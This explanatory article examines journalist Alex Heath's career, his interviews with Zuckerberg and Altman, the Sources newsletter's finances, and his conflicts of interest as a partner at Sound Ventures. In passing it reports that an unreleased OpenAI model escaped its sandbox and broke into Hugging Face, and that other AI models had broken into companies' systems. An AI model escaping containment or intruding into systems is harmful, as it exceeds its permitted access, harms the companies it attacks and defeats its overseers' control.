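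Heath interviewed Zuckerberg again in September, on the occasion of Connect. The interview, Zuckerberg and Heath (2025), *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, was the first episode of Access, the podcast Heath had just started with Ellis Hamburger. Zuckerberg's most widely repeated remark was about spending. He said it would be unfortunate if Meta wasted a couple of hundred billion dollars, but "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning that it would be worse to build too little. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, also reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stay out of "partisan politics", as he had told Heath a year before. Two weeks before the interview, Zuckerberg had dined with President Trump at the White House.

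### 2026: the essay and the agent

In August 2026, Zuckerberg called Heath from a boat, through his smart glasses, to discuss Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay he was about to publish. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg was publishing it now because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models". He also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch, and recruiting had been one of his aims in January 2024 too.

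Heath was most interested in what Zuckerberg wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better versions of themselves. Zuckerberg assumed that every serious lab would have to devote a lot of computing power to this or fall behind. He proposed building enough capacity that most of it could still be used for people's own goals. Heath called this "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". That seems right, because limiting self-improvement to a minority of the computing power doesn't limit its speed if the total keeps growing.

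Zuckerberg also promised that an independent committee of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether the company followed them. Heath pointed out that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him choose the board.

Others were harsher about the essay. 404 Media called it deranged. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to pause advanced AI development, told Fortune (2026) that nobody had shown they could control something so much more capable than people. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently broken into other companies' systems.

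The following month Heath interviewed Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters for the second episode of the Sources podcast. He released the episode the day Meta launched Muse, an agent that works around the clock on its own virtual computer. Heath had been using Muse for several days and wrote in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that he was "impressed". Zuckerberg told him that Meta was working on a system in which "even Meta cannot see" what Muse does for a user. The Next Web observed that outsiders could not check this claim until Meta published the details.

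Heath also asked whether Meta's next large model, codenamed Watermelon, would match the best in the industry. Zuckerberg would not commit himself.

Muse topped the American download charts in under two weeks and had more than 2.5 million downloads by 22 September, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026). In October, Zuckerberg and Wang discussed another new model on a podcast by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The show notes for *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) list "frontier coding" among the model's features.

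All this makes Heath's August 2025 analysis look half right. He was right about how Meta would present itself. Zuckerberg told Heath that he uses Muse to plan baking projects with his daughter and to get criticism of his martial arts training. Osmonbekov (2026) contrasted this "domestic vision" with the agents for automating office work that rival labs were releasing. But a company that has given up on beating ChatGPT doesn't usually offer people 100 million free tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a week, train coding models, or spend as much as Meta is spending. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) put the bet at more than $100 billion and reported that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

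The competition had also moved from chatbots to agents, and Meta was still competing, now with a different product. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Kantrowitz (2026) quoted Bosworth as saying that a leading model was very important but that "having that alone doesn't mean you win".

### Open source and risk

Zuckerberg never gave Heath an unconditional promise on open source. In September 2023 he said he was no "zealot" about it and favored it only a little more than other big companies did. He spoke openly about Meta's commercial reason for sharing its infrastructure. Meta has no cloud business, so it loses little by giving the infrastructure away and gains when other people improve it.

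In April 2024 Heath asked whether Meta might close a model if winning required it. Zuckerberg said the company wanted to open source everything but could not decide until a model had finished training and safety checks. He believed that nothing anyone would build in the next year would come close to posing an existential risk. Heath's next question in the published interview was about running out of training data, and the interview did not cover what Zuckerberg would do after that year.

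He supported open source most firmly in public that summer, when he wrote that it was "necessary for a positive AI future", a line Fortune (2025) recalled a year later. By then he had written in the "personal superintelligence" manifesto that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new lab, as a closed model. In August he partly returned to his earlier position when Meta promised to release the weights of a later version, and Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) described a "media blitz" about competing with China. A month later he reminded Heath that not everything Meta did was open.

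Zuckerberg's statements about the dangers of AI have been more consistent. In 2023 he told Heath that if there were a single closed superintelligence and someone found a way to exploit it, everyone would suffer at once. On the 2026 podcast he said he was "much more worried" about a few labs controlling powerful AI than about wide access to it. He called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train advanced models and not release them, and Heath named Anthropic and OpenAI in a follow-up question. Zuckerberg's remedy for AI that can hack is to give everyone an AI to protect their own systems, which works only if defenders can fix weaknesses as fast as attackers find them.

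Zuckerberg's meaning of sharing has changed. In 2023 and 2024 he mostly meant releasing weights that anyone could download and run without Meta's permission. With Muse he means offering accounts on a service that Meta runs and can switch off, which does much less to spread power. In 2023 he warned Heath that companies selling closed models were "talking their book" when they stressed the dangers of open ones. Siegler said the same of Zuckerberg's case for openness, but added that Zuckerberg could still be right.

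### Dinner with Altman, on stage with Krieger

The headline on Command Line's issue of 15 August 2025 was "I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco". Heath was one of ten reporters who talked to him. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* explains that OpenAI had invited them to a San Francisco restaurant a week after releasing GPT-5, when users were furious that the company had abruptly withdrawn its older models. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, welcomed the invitation but also called it "damage control". He gave $200 to a press freedom charity instead of paying for his meal. Another guest wondered in *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* whether an executive was passing the lamb skewers in the hope of kinder coverage.

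Altman admitted to the reporters that OpenAI had botched the launch and that AI might be in a bubble. He predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions on data centers. He was also interested in buying Google's Chrome browser, but a few weeks later a judge declined to make Google sell it.

Ten reporters were at the table, so their accounts can be compared. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", while Newton quotes him as saying "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". The meaning is the same, but the wording of even on-the-record quotes depends on what reporters capture on their phones or in their notebooks. The restaurant was loud, and Newton was relying partly on handwritten notes.

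Heath interviewed Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, on stage at the HumanX conference in March 2025 and published the interview in Command Line as *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race*. Krieger said that Anthropic would concentrate on building the best models and on agents for particular kinds of work, and that a mass-market assistant was not on its "critical path". The first of these agents was Claude Code, its programming tool, which had gained 100,000 users in its first week.

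Heath asked how Anthropic decides when to compete with its own customers, since Claude Code does much the same job as Cursor, a coding tool that runs on Anthropic's models. Krieger called it "a really delicate question" and said he had phoned Cursor's chief executive before the launch to warn him. He thought the two products were complementary. He had named the product Anthropic was betting on, Claude Code, which later became one of the company's main businesses. He would not discuss the terms of Anthropic's deal to help power Amazon's Alexa.

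## From The Verge to Sources and venture capital

Command Line appears to have ended with the issue of 5 September 2025. On 16 September Heath announced that he had left The Verge to start Sources, a newsletter on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. He had no outside funding. He promised at least two issues a week, one of them free. The first paid issue came out on 17 September with a preview of his latest Zuckerberg interview. The full interview was the first episode of his new podcast, Access, on 18 September.

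After leaving his job at The Verge, Heath stayed on as a contributor, and the site would republish one issue of Sources a week. Roush (2025) reported in *Heath departs The Verge, to launch podcast, publication* that Vox Media, The Verge's owner, was his partner in Access, which came out every Thursday. His co-host, Ellis Hamburger, was a former Verge reporter who by then worked as a brand strategist, helping companies present themselves.

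The Verge republished issues for at least four months, and the feed that carried them, *Sources*, was still updating on 25 January 2026. In December the site's author page called Heath "Sources author, Verge contributor", but by June The Verge had cut this to "Sources author", so the arrangement had probably ended by then. *Access*, the podcast he co-hosted, may have gone on longer. In June the *Sources* entry on Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, still listed him as the podcast's co-host, though directories are often out of date. By the end of August he was promoting a different podcast, also called *Sources*, owned by his company.

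Heath explained why he left in an interview excerpted in *Tech journalist Heath on striking out on his own* (Roush, 2025). He had been thinking about leaving for a long time, none of his friends who had gone independent regretted it, and he had spent his career writing about people who start companies. In the launch post, he also argued that individuals were becoming more influential than brands and that the media industry was in "a great period of unbundling".

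The Verge had included Command Line in its site-wide subscription, but on Substack Heath could count the people who were paying specifically for his work.

### Readers and sponsors

A subscription to Sources cost $15 a month or $99 a year in mid-2026, according to the directory Sidestack. The monthly price was more than double Command Line's old one. Sidestack listed the number of paying subscribers only as "100+".

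In September 2026 Heath told Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, that Sources had brought in more than $1 million since its launch, largely from sponsors. The sponsors' large share is easy to believe. Reaching $1 million from subscriptions alone would have taken about 10,000 people on the annual plan, and "100+" seems to mean hundreds of subscribers. Even 999 of them paying monthly for a full year would have brought in only about $180,000.

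In the launch post, Heath had written that he could not build a profitable publication "without making something worth paying for", and subscribers could reasonably have concluded that they would be the ones paying. He had also called Sources "a reader-supported publication", but that is stock text that Substack puts above its subscription buttons, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered promise. Heath's first year fits fairly well with Patel's view that independent creators need brand deals to survive.

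Sponsors pay more for who reads Sources than for how many people do. On the newsletter's About page, Heath names Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia among his subscribers' employers and invites advertisers to get in touch. One sponsor in September 2026 was Constellation, an American power company with contracts to supply nuclear electricity to Microsoft and Meta. The Verge had a sales department between Heath and the advertisers, but he owns Sources, where advertising inquiries go to the same email address as everything else.

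### From scoops to interviews

Heath promoted the launch of Sources by citing his scoops. He told readers that he had "leaked many internal meetings and product roadmaps" and that his stories had "ruined board meetings". One of the scoops he listed was "Sam Altman overturning an attempted boardroom coup at OpenAI". Altman's side would describe it that way, but the directors had the authority to fire their chief executive.

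The early issues of Sources continued Command Line's coverage of AI companies and the people who run them. In September 2025 Heath reported that Fidji Simo was meeting candidates to lead a team that would bring advertising to ChatGPT, and the following January OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads. He also published part of a Slack note in which Altman told employees that he wanted OpenAI to have 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033. That is roughly the output of 250 large nuclear reactors, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could find the money or the electricity for it.

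Heath's biggest scoop of 2026 was probably one he reported for TIME. On 18 August, he reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI itself said it was slowing the development and release of new models.

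Heath later described the slowdown more narrowly. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, he wrote that OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed one major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This account, which falls well short of a general pause, is probably the safer one to rely on.

Meanwhile, the newsletter's description of itself was changing. In January, *I deeply regret not paying more attention to AI as a field* (Walk, 2026) quoted a description that promised "original reporting and unique access". In early April, the wording in another directory entry, Newsletterly's *Sources*, was "original reporting, analysis, and interviews", with an invitation to send sensitive tips over Signal. By 18 June, the About page offered "original analysis and exclusive interviews". The description no longer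 mentioned reporting, and the promised frequency had fallen from three or four issues a week to two or three.

Heath had described his business differently in February. According to TBPN Digest's *Sources' Alex Heath on breaking scoops, using AI as his editor* (2026), an automated summary of his conversation with the technology talk show TBPN, he said that using Anthropic's Claude as his first editor halved the time a story took to write. He said his advantage now lay in his network and his scoops. Interviews may have proved easier to sell to sponsors, and they are easier to combine with the job he took next.

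### Sound Ventures

On 10 September 2026 Heath announced in Sources that he was becoming a partner at Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm in Los Angeles (*Joining Sound Ventures*). "I am hanging up my capital J journalist hat," he told Newcomer. He was giving up adversarial scoops, the kind that companies don't want published, but would keep writing and doing long interviews. He would also continue to own Sources and run it separately from the firm.

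Guy Oseary, a talent manager whose clients include Madonna, founded Sound with the actor Ashton Kutcher. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ashton Kutcher is leaving Sound Ventures to start a new VC firm* that Kutcher was leaving after 11 years to start another firm. Heath, who had never invested in a startup, became one of three people at Sound with the title of partner.

Sound had made some very good investments. In 2023, according to Newcomer, it put $55 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $27 billion and $35 million into Anthropic at a valuation of $5 billion. It also backed Hugging Face that year. It later put another $370 million into OpenAI and about $400 million into Anthropic through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to pool investors' money for a single investment. In total, Sound has put about $860 million into the two companies, nearly three times the $300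 million it was trying to raise for its next fund when it hired Heath.

### Where the interests conflict

Sound employs Heath as an investor, while sponsors and subscribers pay for Sources. Partners at venture firms usually receive a salary and a share of the profits on investments. Heath gave no details of his pay in his announcement, so readers can't tell whether he profits directly from the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic or only from Sound's future investments. He benefits from the older stakes either way, because a firm with good returns finds it easier to raise its next fund.

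The same companies supply guests for his podcast. In the clearest case, three weeks after he joined, he interviewed Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI about Dots, a personal agent the company was adding to ChatGPT. A friendly interview about a new product helps OpenAI and therefore Sound.

Executives at rival companies present a different problem, because Heath's firm has money in their competitors. Zuckerberg's Muse competes with Dots, and Google's Gemini competes with the models of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Heath is hard on Zuckerberg or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listeners may wonder whether his firm's investments are the reason, and the executives may be more guarded with him.

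Founders of young companies may be the hardest case. Heath told Newcomer that he would write about startups, including some he invests in. An investor who hopes to join a company's next funding round has good reason to keep its founder happy, and the founder may see the interview as the start of a pitch. One reader commented under Heath's announcement, "Excited to share some deals with you!"

Heath's explanation of the job makes it harder to accept that the firm and the newsletter are separate. He argued that as AI makes software cheaper to build, startups will need to know how to tell their story and reach people, and helping them do so is central to Sound's plans. Heath owns a publication that reaches the people those startups want to reach. Even if nobody at Sound ever suggests a guest, founders choosing between investors will know that one of Sound's partners has a podcast.

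### What readers knew, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August | TIME publishes Heath's report on OpenAI's slowdown |
| 26 August | TIME publishes his profile of OpenAI and its leaders |
| 1 September | Altman is the first guest on the Sources podcast |
| 8 September | Zuckerberg is the second |
| 10 September | Heath announces that he is joining Sound |
| 1 October | Embiricos appears on the podcast |

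The profile, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), was a cover story based on extensive interviews with the company's leaders. The podcast interview with Altman followed within a week. Sources said in its *Trailer* that the interview would cover OpenAI's next models, the break-in at Hugging Face, personal devices, robots and the path to AGI. Sound had invested in both Hugging Face and the company whose model hacked it. The day before the episode, the podcast's site described its host as having covered Silicon Valley "as a journalist for more than a decade" (Sources, 2026).

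Heath wrote that he had met Oseary about a year earlier, which would be around the time he started Sources. They first discussed a role as an adviser, and then he asked himself, "What if I went all in?" He did not say when those conversations took place, or whether TIME's editors or Altman knew about them. But a partnership rarely comes together in nine days, so Heath was probably at least considering a job with an OpenAI investor while he was interviewing OpenAI's chief executive. Readers of the profile would have wanted to know that. But an investor in OpenAI would probably not have wanted to publicize an escaped model and a delayed training run, so Heath's report of 18 August counts against the idea that he was already going easy on the company.

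TIME (2024) had announced a multi-year deal that gave OpenAI access to a century of its articles, and Axios' *Time strikes licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) reported that Vox Media had signed a deal with OpenAI the month before. Such deals usually pay the publisher, which is a reason for some caution about its coverage of OpenAI. But they don't give the reporter a personal interest in the company's value, as a partnership in a firm that owns shares in it may.

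Anyone who read the 10 September announcement knew about Heath's new job, but new readers could easily miss it. On 1 November the About page still described his decade of reporting and his awards without mentioning Sound, and the newsletter's home page summarized the Embiricos episode without mentioning the firm's stake in OpenAI. A sentence in each place would have been enough to inform new readers.

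### Answers and criticism

Heath has not denied the conflict. "This world is pretty blurry," he told Newcomer, adding that there was still room for good conversations and for "getting founders to open up". He has promised guests from "in and beyond Sound's portfolio". The best argument in his favor is that he stopped calling himself a journalist, so the audience can judge him as an investor who interviews people. Investors sometimes ask better questions about a business than reporters do. By giving up adversarial scoops, he also avoids publishing leaks that could damage his firm's competitors.

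It also means he won't publish leaks that could damage his firm's companies, and readers can't get those stories from an executive on a podcast.

Newcomer asked Oseary how he felt about Heath keeping Sources. "I still manage Madonna," Oseary replied. "I still manage the Red Hot Chili Peppers." That is a fair answer to whether a partner at Sound can have a second job, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest, because readers rely on Heath, unlike Oseary's musicians, for an independent view of OpenAI.

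Newcomer was mild, calling Heath "a now not-so-independent tech media persona". In December, Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* was much tougher on the kind of show he now hosts, criticizing podcasts by and for AI insiders for treating energy use and regulation as side issues. Its examples included *All-In*, whose four hosts are venture capitalists, and TBPN, which OpenAI bought in the spring for more than $100 million. Heath is more independent than TBPN's hosts because he owns his show, but his position is close to that of the *All-In* investors. His choice of subjects is somewhat better than the criticism suggests. He asked Altman about the Hugging Face break-in and why people hate AI, and discussed AI's "trust problem" with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

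### Sources since September

Between Heath's announcement and the end of October, Sources (2026) listed ten items, all of them podcast interviews. Besides Nadella and Embiricos, the guests included the chief executives of Salesforce, Qualcomm, Robinhood and Shopify. Three episodes featured the heads of AI startups: Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies; Factory, which makes coding agents; and Reflection, which had just released its first open-weight model.

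Pichai appeared on 21 October, in an episode just under an hour long. He and Heath discussed the release of Gemini 4 Argon, leadership changes at Google DeepMind, the driverless car company Waymo and the idea of putting data centers in space. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, so Heath's firm and Pichai's both stood to gain if Anthropic did well.
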